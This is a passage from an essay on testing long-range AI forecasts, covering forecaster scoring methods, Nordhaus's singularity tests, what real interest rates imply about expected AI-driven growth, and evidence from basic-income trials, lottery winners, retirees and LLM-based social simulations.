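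The weakness, that people don't report knowledge few others share, is easiest to see in a simpler method that rewards two people for giving the same answer. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph does better to write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the exact species.

Forecasters can face the same temptation, for example when they have good private reasons to give an event a 30% chance but expect the other group to say 10%.

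| Your answer | Expected penalty if organisers score you on the outcome | Penalty if they score you on the other group's 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0 |

Both columns use squared errors, as the Brier score does. Answering honestly gives the better score in the first column but the worse one in the second. Using a group's median reduces this problem, because one member's answer has little effect on the median and several members may have the same private information. It also makes collusion harder, but it doesn't help when both groups are wrong for the same reason.

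Forecasters can agree and still be wrong, as has already happened with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters tend to forecast similar progress, and that in earlier work both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on three well-known tests. If organisers had scored the two groups on how closely they agreed, both could have scored well despite making the same mistake. Agreement is better evidence of accuracy when groups rely on different information, but superforecasters who answer questions about AI read much of what AI experts write.

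In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using such scores to supplement ordinary accuracy, not replace it. They would also use them to judge which questions are informative and which explanations are insightful, since no future event will determine either.

### When a share of votes became a probability

LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal showed that panelists had instead estimated what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. An expected share of votes can differ greatly from the probability of an outcome. For example, a candidate who expects 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

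The answers can be far apart. Suppose someone believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 90% of panelists will say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% will say so if it isn't.

| Question | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| What share of panelists will say "rapid", if organisers score the squared error? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% |
| What share will say it, if organisers score the absolute error? | 20% |

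The last answer is lower because the median outcome minimizes expected absolute error, and here the median is 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Few panelists would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody can now tell how many of the answers behind the 23% were probabilities and how many were predicted votes.

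The institute corrected the report and defended the design. It argued that if it had asked only for the chance of rapid progress, people could still disagree in 2030 about whether progress had been rapid, and nobody could score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. Both replies are fair, but only a handful of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress as a whole, so people were especially likely to quote this one. titotal suggested asking panelists for their own probability and then adding a separate question that organisers can score.

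Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious, with robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Panelists had to choose among three scenarios, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow one described had no way to say so. This objection is weaker now for programming, where AI has advanced quickly, but it may still hold for household robots.

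Karger and colleagues similarly asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge to be the best match, so the economists' 14% is the probability that the panel would choose the rapid-progress scenario, rather than the probability of rapid progress itself.

### Consistency checks and AI forecasters

Researchers can also look for contradictions within one person's forecasts, without waiting for results. If someone gives a 60% chance that AGI will exist by 2050 and a 50% chance that it won't, the total is 110%, so at least one number is wrong. A bettor could sell that person two tickets, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if AGI exists by 2050 and one for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't, and keep 10 cents either way.

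*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns this idea into a score for AI systems. The score is the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against a set of forecasts. The threshold for failure is a contradiction about as large as giving the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. The score is stricter for probabilities near 0 or 1, where a small difference matters more.

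Karger and colleagues applied simpler checks to people's forecasts. Each person's probabilities for the three scenarios had to add up to one, and their overall forecast had to fit their forecasts for each scenario. For example, someone who expects 2% growth with slow progress, 3% with moderate and 5% with rapid can't sensibly expect 6% overall. They invited people who failed a check to revise their answers, and the revisions hardly changed the group results.

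Consistency checks catch careless answers and misread questions, but they can't detect forecasts that are consistent but wrong. Someone who gives a 99% chance that AGI will arrive next week and a 1% chance that it won't would pass. A whole panel can also pass if its members all reason correctly from the same wrong trend.

Consistency checks suit AI forecasters well because a program can answer thousands of related questions cheaply. In 2026 AI forecasters nearly matched professionals on short-range questions, so they could serve as an inexpensive reference group for reciprocal scoring. But their skill on questions that resolve within months is no better a guide to their accuracy about 2050 than a superforecaster's skill is. AI systems that learned from much the same text may also agree for that reason alone.

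## Can economic data and market prices show the change coming?

People who lend money for 30 years, or borrow it to build a data centre, have much more to lose by being wrong about the future than people who answer a survey about 2050. Economic statistics and prices record what these lenders and borrowers do. William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, searched national statistics for signs of an approaching singularity. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked at interest rates instead.

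### Nordhaus's economic singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021; working paper 2015) defines a singularity as a sharp acceleration in economic growth, caused by improvements in computing and AI spreading through the economy. A superintelligence confined to a laboratory wouldn't meet this definition, but fairly unintelligent machines might if enough firms used them.

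Whether growth accelerates depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, especially human labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their use of computing per hour of labour when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour.

Suppose the price of computing halves. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much of it per hour of labour, so their spending on computing rises by 19% relative to their spending on labour. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls by 13%. After ten halvings, relative spending is 5.7 times its starting level with the higher elasticity and a quarter of its starting level with the lower one.

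Improving an input adds to growth in proportion to that input's share of total costs. If computing improves by 10% a year and makes up 5% of costs, it adds about half a percentage point to growth. At 50% of costs, it would add five points. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which Nordhaus keeps labour constant, makes capital 10% more effective every year and sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1.25. Growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays the same. With an elasticity below 1, computing becomes so cheap that further improvements add little to growth, and the tasks that computers can't do hold the economy back.

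### The tests, then and now

Nordhaus looked for this process in US data. He checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods with falling prices, and he ran six tests on the supply side. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises these tests. The last column adds recent evidence.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | 2025–2026 |
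|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods with falling prices | No strong shift | AI revenue is soaring, but is only about 0.3% of US GDP |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Above 2% a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s |
| Capital's share of income heads for 100% | Rising by about half a point a year | About 47%, a record, on one measure |
| Capital goods get rapidly cheaper | Only slowly, outside computing | No sign of a broad fall |
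| Capital grows faster than output | It was growing more slowly | AI investment is booming, but is small beside the existing stock |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Rising, but over a century from dominance | Probably rising faster, given the growth in AI chips |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | No general acceleration; slower growth in jobs exposed to AI |

In four of the six supply-side tests for a singularity, the data moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. In the other two, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising as predicted, but so slowly that Nordhaus put any singularity after 2100.

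Productivity has since moved in the direction he was looking for, and the two series that were already rising have probably sped up, but all three changes are small so far. US productivity grew by about 3% a year for several years around 2000, and no singularity followed. If capital's share kept rising by half a point a year from 47%, it would take about a century to approach 100%. The ratio of capital to output can't change quickly either, because the US capital stock is worth roughly three years of GDP, and extra investment of 2% of GDP raises that stock by less than 1% a year.

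The wage test is the least convincing of the seven. In Nordhaus's model, workers become more valuable as capital accumulates around them, so wages rise rapidly. In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, wages can rise and later collapse. Slow wage growth is therefore evidence against Nordhaus's version of the singularity, but not against every version.

All the tests also assume that computing will replace labour about as easily in future as it has in the past. Earlier computers were tools that needed an operator. If AI agents can do whole jobs, the elasticity of substitution could rise well above 1 within a few years, and these statistics would show the rise only after firms had reorganised.

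### Why interest rates should move first

Expectations affect long-term interest rates immediately. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates minus inflation) would already be high. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

The standard formula for the real interest rate, *r*, is *r* = *ρ* + *θg*, where *ρ* is people's impatience and *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption. *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *θ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

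Suppose impatience is 1%, *θ* is 1 and people expect to be 15% richer next year. They have little reason to save, because they expect to need the money less then. To lend a dollar, they would want about 1.15 × 1.01 = $1.16 back after a year, a real interest rate of 16%. With expected growth of 2%, the rate would be 3%.

Expecting a catastrophe also raises interest rates, because people save less for years they may not live to see. If people think there is a 2% chance each year that humanity will die out, rates rise by about two percentage points. High rates therefore can't show whether investors expect a good future or a catastrophe. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows formally that "doom" and "bliss" affect bond prices identically, because money is useless both after extinction and when everything is free.

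In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues tested whether real interest rates rise with expected growth. They took real rates from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They found a similar link using professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries. The bond data cover only two or three decades, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily and provide few independent observations. None of those periods included growth close to 15%, so applying the formula to explosive growth goes far beyond the evidence.

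### What bond prices imply in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, US inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.93% over 10 years and 3.31% over 30, according to *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), from the Chinese business news service 第一财经. Thirty years at 3.31% is equivalent to ten years at 2.93% followed by twenty at about 3.5%. With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, a rate of 3.5% implies that investors expect growth of about 2.5% a year between 2036 and 2056, when many forecasters expect AGI.

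This isn't the same as giving explosive growth no chance. Suppose investors consider two futures. In one, growth stays at 2% for 30 years. In the other, it stays at 2% for ten years and then jumps to 15% for twenty. The formula gives these 30-year real yields:

| Chance investors give to the explosion | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

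The yield rises slowly at first as explosive growth becomes more likely, because bond buyers care most about the future in which they will need the money. If explosive growth comes, they will be rich anyway, so the possibility hardly lowers what they will pay for a bond today. A yield of 3.31% is therefore hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of explosive growth, but consistent with a 10% chance. It doesn't show that investors believe the chance is 10%, because nobody knows to within a fraction of a point what the yield would be without AI.

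Halperin described a similar limit in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, which he thought ruled out any strong expectation of 30% growth in the near future. He said 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect only 3.5% growth even with rapid AI progress. If they are right, bond yields may never give a clear signal.

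### Why have real rates risen?

Real rates have risen considerably since Chow and colleagues wrote their essay, as they would if investors were starting to expect faster growth. In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) found that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February was in real rates. Fear of inflation also explains little of the level of 30-year yields, since the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields at that maturity was only about 2.1 percentage points in early December.

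Heavy borrowing could also explain the rise. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest in over a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026) reported that companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, about twice as much as in all of 2025, and that the US government was expected to borrow about $1.9 trillion, or 6% of GDP. Lenders may want higher rates to take on this much debt even if they expect no change in growth.

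Economists and strategists disagree about which cause of rising bond yields matters most. A JPMorgan strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) thought investors might be anticipating an AI productivity boom. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits. AI shares fell sharply in early November, partly because investors feared tighter rules for data centres, yet long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks argues that yields should have fallen if AI investment had been holding them up. But yields had fallen during an AI scare three weeks earlier. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) describes a day in October when the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points, despite two reports of higher inflation than expected.

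Neither episode is conclusive, because many other things affect yields in any given week. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, instead looked at many pieces of news and the natural rate of interest, which is roughly the short-term real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. News about AI didn't explain the rate's recent rise, and neither did news about government finances or monetary policy. Because the cause is still unknown, the rise is weak evidence that investors expect explosive growth.

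### Good news about AI, lower yields

The interest-rate test has a more serious problem if good news about AI makes yields fall. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields before and after 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines occurred mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

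In the simplest model, with *θ* at 2, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. If all 30 effects had been permanent, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points in three years, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi call the effects large and the model's assumptions restrictive.

Other effects, if strong enough, could keep yields low even while investors became more confident that AI would transform the economy. AI might enrich people who own shares while those who buy safe bonds fear for their jobs and save more. The new wealth might go to rich households that save most of their income, or faster growth might make US government debt safer. The formula misses all of these effects because it treats the population as one average person.

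It is also possible to make the opposite error and read too much optimism into high interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives because ownership will matter more afterwards. In the model, interest rates could reach 10–16% well before any breakthrough, even as the return on productive capital fell. High rates would then reflect competition for ownership as much as an expectation of general prosperity.

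Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of expected economic growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. People who expect more of the same food and furniture have less reason to save, but people who expect a treatment in 2045 that adds twenty healthy years to life have a good reason to save for it. Kurzweil's forecasts are largely about new goods of this kind, so someone who believed them might save more than a sceptic would.

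### Could investors simply be wrong?

Chow and colleagues acknowledged in their essay that low rates might mean investors were badly underestimating AI. An investor who believes this can bet on higher rates by selling borrowed long-term bonds and buying them back later. If the 30-year rate rises by one percentage point, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years loses about 26% of its value. The investor can profit as soon as others come to agree and rates rise, even before AI has transformed anything.

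But other investors may take fifteen years to change their minds, and few funds would keep their clients through fifteen years of losses. People who expect extinction have even less to gain from betting on it, since they couldn't collect afterwards. Their best response is to borrow and spend now, but banks limit how much most people can borrow. So a small group of well-informed people might be right about AI without moving bond prices much.

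In February 2026, share prices fell after Citrini published an essay imagining a 2028 economy in which AI had replaced so many office workers that spending collapsed. Halperin took the fall as a sign of how far ahead investors look, though he didn't find the essay's economics convincing. It might equally show that many investors hadn't considered the possibility until they read about it. When prices react strongly to a story that contains no new facts, they are a poor substitute for a considered forecast.

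### What AI company valuations imply

High valuations of AI companies need not contradict the bond market, because they require much less growth than they might seem to. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. Investors who wanted a return of 10% a year and received no dividends would need it to be worth about $805 billion by late 2030. At a price of 20 times yearly profit, it would have to earn about $40 billion a year, or 0.12% of US GDP. It could earn this by taking business from other software companies or by doing work slightly more cheaply than people do.

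Faster growth may not raise share prices in general. If dividends grow with the economy and there is no risk, the price of a share is its yearly dividend divided by *r* − *g*. By the interest-rate formula, *r* − *g* equals *ρ* + (*θ* − 1)*g*. When *θ* is 1, this is *ρ* whatever the growth rate, so faster growth leaves the price unchanged. When *θ* is 2 and *ρ* is 1%, raising expected growth from 2% to 15% cuts the price from about 33 times the dividend to about 6 times, because investors discount future dividends so much more heavily that it outweighs the dividends' faster growth. A risk of extinction lowers share prices further.

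Company valuations mostly imply that investors expect some AI firms to be very profitable. This is compatible with bond yields, which suggest that investors don't confidently expect most people to become far richer within 30 years.

AI companies' spending may be more informative than their market value. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter, who argue that the huge investments of large technology firms, combined with industry forecasts, imply high expectations of GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. The managers making these investments may know more about AI than bond investors do, but they may also be spending partly for fear of falling behind their rivals.

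### What GDP leaves out

Life could change a great deal without much effect on measured growth, because GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If a student replaces a $50 tutor with a free chatbot that teaches just as well, the student is better off but measured spending on tutoring falls by $50. Companionship from a free AI model hardly appears in GDP.

Official figures can also understate falls in price. Statisticians try to adjust for improvements in quality, but they often miss gains when an entirely new product replaces an old one. In the 1990s Nordhaus showed that conventional price indexes had missed most of the fall in the true cost of light since 1800, as people moved from candles to gas lamps and then to electric bulbs. If AI replaces a $300 consultation with a two-cent answer, official figures could miss much of the gain.

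Inflation-linked bonds have the same weakness. If the official index overstates inflation by one percentage point, a bond that pays 3.3% above the index pays 4.3% above the true rise in the cost of living. An error of that size could easily hide the difference between expected growth of 2% and 3%, but only a far larger one could hide expected growth of 15%.

GDP can also overstate progress. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a good use for the computers, so fast growth early in an AI boom may mainly reflect spending on AI rather than benefits from it.

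### What would count as early evidence?

A single series can mislead, so several should move together. The thresholds below are judgements, set above what an ordinary boom would usually produce.

| Measure | Recent level | Early evidence for explosive growth | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate implied for 2036–2056 | 3.5% | Above 6%, including in countries with small deficits | Heavy borrowing; fear of catastrophe |
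| US productivity growth | Above 2% a year | Above 4% for three years | Recovery from a recession |
| Capital's share of income | 47% | Up five points in three years while growth accelerates | Weaker competition between firms |
| Investment | Booming in data centres | Equally rapid in factories, power stations and robots | Speculation |

The combination would be much stronger evidence than any one row. A debt crisis, for example, could raise interest rates but wouldn't normally double productivity growth. A speculative boom could lead firms to build many factories, but output per worker would eventually fall short of expectations. Nordhaus's elasticity provides another test. As AI gets cheaper, firms should spend a growing share of their budgets on it, and total output should grow faster as that share rises.

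Several more years of normal economic growth should lower anyone's confidence in explosive growth, but only modestly if they expected it to start late. For example, someone might give explosive growth before 2056 a 30% chance. They might also think that growth figures in 2030 have a 70% chance of looking normal if explosive growth is coming by then, and a 95% chance if it isn't. Normal figures in 2030 would then lower their estimate from 30% to 24%. Someone who expected growth to take off by 2028 would have to lower their estimate much further.

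Normal economic growth would be very little evidence against forecasts that don't require explosive growth. In an economy growing at 2% a year, a third of adults could still confide in a machine every day, and a government could hand its police work to robots.

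## Can trials and comparable groups show how people would live?

We can learn little from growth figures or bond yields about how people would spend their days if machines did most of the work. But many people already live without a job, or could afford to, and researchers have followed them for decades. These are comparable groups, people who already live under a condthat a forecast predicts for everyone. Where no such group exists, researchers can sometimes create the condition for a few volunteers, as they did by asking people to talk to an AI companion every day.

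Trials and comparable groups are well suited to studying life without necessary work because there is so much evidence about it. Kurzweil expects abundance, and thinks the main struggle left will be finding purpose and meaning. Many people doubt that people can have a sense of purpose without jobs.

### People who live without work

Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, compared research on five groups for Google DeepMind.

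| Group | What resembles the forecast | What researchers found | What differs from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | They lose work against their will | Lower life satisfaction and worse health | Most of their neighbours still work |
| Lottery winners | They need wages less, or not at all | 85–89% keep working | They still have jobs to keep |
| Retirees | They live without work for years | Over 90% are satisfied with their lives in US surveys | They are older, and others think they have earned their rest |
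| Citizens of Gulf states | The state offers them comfortable jobs | Public employees in Arab countries are happier than private ones | Oil pays for the jobs, and foreigners do much of the other work |
| Financially dependent spouses | Someone else meets their needs | Wellbeing depends on whether they wanted to stay at home | They depend on a partner, not on a state or a machine |

Whether people chose to stop working seems to matter more than whether they work. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that illness, redundancy or family duties forced them out. They report worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for differences in health and income. In a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse adjusted than all the others, including those who worked only for the money and would have preferred to be at home. These studies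 did not randomly assign people to work or not, so earlier problems that the adjustments missed may explain some of the difference.

Factory closures come closer to an experiment, because healthy and unhealthy workers both lose their jobs. In a Danish study, workers who lost their jobs this way had a 79% higher risk of death in the year of the closure, and still had an 11% higher risk 20 years later. If 2 in 1,000 would normally have died in that first year, a 79% rise means between 3 and 4. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so lost income probably explains only part of the harm. But money still matters. Another study found that closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, and that savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe.

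The clearest evidence about status comes from people who "retire from unemployment". When unemployed Germans reached retirement age and became pensioners, their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age, again with no significant rise in government payments or social activity. Some may simply have been relieved that they no longer had to look for a job, but that relief also depends on living in a society that expects them to look.

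The answer also depends on whether happiness is measured as day-to-day mood or as life satisfaction. Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but their average day-to-day mood is about the same because they have more time for leisure. Anyone who forecasts that people will be happy without work should therefore say which measure they mean.

Retirement shows that people can adapt. In one study that followed retirees over time, about 70% had almost the same wellbeing before and after, about 25% dipped and then recovered, and about 5% improved. The sample included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so these figures may be too optimistic. Even an hour or two of volunteering a week seems to help. However, researchers who compared countries with different retirement rules found that early retirement causes a significant drop in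 cognitive ability.

### Why lottery winners keep their jobs

A lottery comes close to a random trial of wealth, at least among people who buy tickets. The average prize in the studies that Chan and colleagues review ranged from just under $400,000 in Sweden to $7.2 million in one American study. Many of the Swedish winners couldn't have retired comfortably, since $400,000 invested at 4% yields only $16,000 a year. Swedish winners often used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or to work shorter hours. The American evidence is stronger, because even the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average.

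This counts against the forecast that most people would stop working as soon as they could afford to. It is less reassuring about a world in which nobody will hire them, because the winners who enjoyed their work and identified with it were the most likely to stay, and they would lose most if a machine replaced them.

Gulf governments have come closer to creating such a world for their citizens. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60% of their national workforce, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. These jobs offered security, high pay and light workloads. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, governments cut subsidies on necessities and often repressed the protests that followed. Contented citizens had come to depend on an employer they couldn't easily leave, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from AI.

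Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material measures such as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be valuable but "highly insufficient". They left out trials of basic income, partly because most participants still work and need to. They therefore inferred their conclusion from other groups, and the trials are a useful check on it.

### A thousand dollars a month

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest such trials. Two nonprofits gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The payments ran from 2020 to 2023 (OpenResearch, *Unconditional Cash Study*). Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in Illinois and Texas. Their households earned about $29,900 a year on average, so the larger payments raised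 household income by about 40%.

| Outcome | Effect of receiving $1,000 instead of $50 |
|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | Down 4.1 percentage points |
| Hours worked per week | Down 1.3, from about 30 |
| Yearly personal income, without the payments | Down about $1,800 |
| Quality of jobs | No change |
| Starting a business | No detectable change |
| Wellbeing | Higher in the first year, no different afterwards |

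Participants' partners cut their hours by about as much as the participants did, and household earnings fell by about 28 cents for every dollar received. Participants recorded whole days in 15-minute steps on a phone app, and these diaries showed that most of the time saved went to leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that single parents worked 2.8 hours less a week, while other recipients' hours did not change significantly, perhaps because single parents needed the time more.

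The gains in wellbeing faded, which supports Chan and colleagues' view that money isn't enough. If the trial had ended after a year, it would have suggested that cash makes people happier. Some studies of lottery winners do find lasting gains, perhaps because the sums are larger and winners don't lose them after three years. Smaller payments have had mixed effects on work. American mothers who received $333 a month in the Baby's First Years trial didn't work any less, while people who received about $450 a month in Compton, California, earned moderately less.

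None of these trials removed the need to work, because few people can live on $1,000 a month. They show only that most people keep working when they receive a useful supplement to their income.

### Selling games against an AI

Researchers can also create, on a small scale, possible future conditions that no existing group has lived in. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a market in which people competed with an AI at creative work. Participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. Another AI designed games from a single prompt, with no human help and no chance to test the result. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute, under rules that rewarded honest answers.

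In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Games by professional designers and other creative workers drew higher offers than those by amateurs, but still lower offers than the AI's. Both groups had expected their games to beat the AI's, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17. The AI's lead did not change detectably when buyers were told whether a human or the AI had designed a game.

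This is evidence against the forecast that people will keep their jobs because customers prefer human work, but only for a product that costs cents and lasts a minute. A parent choosing a teacher, or a fan buying a concert ticket, may care much more about who does the work. The designers also enjoyed the task. Most would have paid to do it, and 81% were at least moderately proud of their game. If that is typical, people may keep designing games as a hobby after they can no longer earn money from it.

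### A town of AI agents

A simulation can include a whole town, which few trials do. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 AI agents in a model of Lakeside, a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food, ran businesses and set prices. In one set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each.

Thirteen simulated days later, the agents still held 96.7% of the money. By two measures they had spent only 3–4% of it, compared with 20–50% for human households. The human figures usually cover several months, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but the gap is large. Participants in the OpenResearch trial appear to have used nearly all of their payments to buy more or work less. Wages and prices in the simulated town also hardly changed when Regmi and colleagues raised the arrival rate of tourists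 twelvefold, although business revenue rose 4.6-fold.

Regmi and colleagues accounted for every rupee in all 91 runs of their simulation and recalculated the main results with separate software. These checks show that the simulation's accounts balance, but they can't show that its agents behave like people. Replacing the language model behind the agents changed every measured outcome, so the results may be a poor guide to human towns. The results also depended on the length of the run, since the ranking of agents by wealth barely changed over two weeks but shifted considerably in a run of 26 weeks.

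Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed such simulations in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that weak validation was a key problem across the field. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews finding that agents tend to converge on an "average persona". This is a serious flaw when studying how society would divide over AI, because the people at the extremes may matter most.

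The usual way to validate simulated people is to repeat a real experiment with them. *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (2025) reports close agreement with three real studies. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a simulation in which 20,000 agents repeated a 2010 Facebook experiment on voting. As in the original, a message that mentioned friends raised turnout more than a plain one, but the simulated effect was much too strong.

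*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated groups would respond to foreign-policy dilemmas as human groups had. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The human results had also been public since 2022, so they may have been in the model's training data.

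### Acting out the transition

In policy games, people play the officials who would have to respond to powerful AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version that its designers had run about 30 times. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that its centre has run hundreds of simulations. In one series, players act as a committee of the US National Security Council, discuss options for responding to a crisis caused by advanced AI, and make a recommendation to the president.

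Other exercises concern the economy. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a 2026 workshop at which more than 40 experts discussed an imagined 2030 in which economic growth had nearly doubled but underemployment had risen from 8% to 14%. In July the trust and the nonprofit Partnership on AI brought together 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations. The plan, according to Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive*, was to imagine a slow and a fast scenario for 2030 and work backwards to what people should do in 2026.

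The organisers assume the economic outcome, so these workshops can't show whether it is likely. RAND presents its games as preparation, and Partnership on AI presents its scenarios as a way to test assumptions, so neither offers a prediction to score. Games in which players choose freely could produce a prediction. If a hundred separate groups played the same crisis and 80 of them restricted a model, that result could serve as a rough forecast, and organisers could compare it with what governments do when a similar crisis arrives. However, players may choose more boldly than a real president would because they risk nothing.

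### Predicting a trial before anyone runs it

Language models can also predict the results of an experiment, which is cheaper than running it. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. Predictions based on GPT-4's simulated answers were about as accurate as those of a pool of human forecasters, and GPT-4 did well even on studies unpublished when its training ended. It consistently overestimated the size of the effects. Most of these experiments measured survey answers, which are easier to collect than evidence of how people live for three years.

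Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, set a harder test. She asked models without internet access to predict the size of each effect from the plans that researchers had registered before their trials. She compared the predictions with results first released after each model's knowledge cutoff. The full set contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and nearly all the studies were randomised trials.

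Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary from person to person. One standard deviation in the height of adult men is about 7 centimetres. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to less than half a centimetre of height. Most of the effects were small, so it helps to compare the model with simple guesses on the same 21 papers.

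| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

The models' uncertainty estimates were also good. For five of the six, the 80% ranges contained the true result between 75% and 83% of the time. This is much better validation than repeating a famous experiment. Some results might still have leaked into the training data, although the models reported no memory of any and the findings still held when Vivalt removed the best-predicted papers. The sample also favours studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to predict.

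*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns in its title against trusting simulated data just because they look realistic. Vivalt's test avoids that mistake by scoring predictions against real outcomes, but it only works for trials that somebody runs. Even if a model predicted very well how $1,000 a month would affect a thousand Texans in 2027, nobody could use that record to judge its forecast for a country where hardly anyone works.

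### Why small results may not scale

Some of the unhappiness of unemployed people comes from living in a society where most people work. A British study reviewed by Chan and colleagues found that unemployment did less psychological harm to people whose partner was also unemployed, or who lived in a region where unemployment was high among people of their sex. If everyone stopped working, the shame of being unemployed might largely disappear. But widespread job loss can also make things worse. Deaths rise more after job loss where local unemployment is high, and people who still have jobs may become less happy because they fear losing them.

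The comparison is therefore most useful when some people lose their jobs and others keep them. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, about 88% of the American workforce still has a job. The rest would probably feel much as unemployed people do now.

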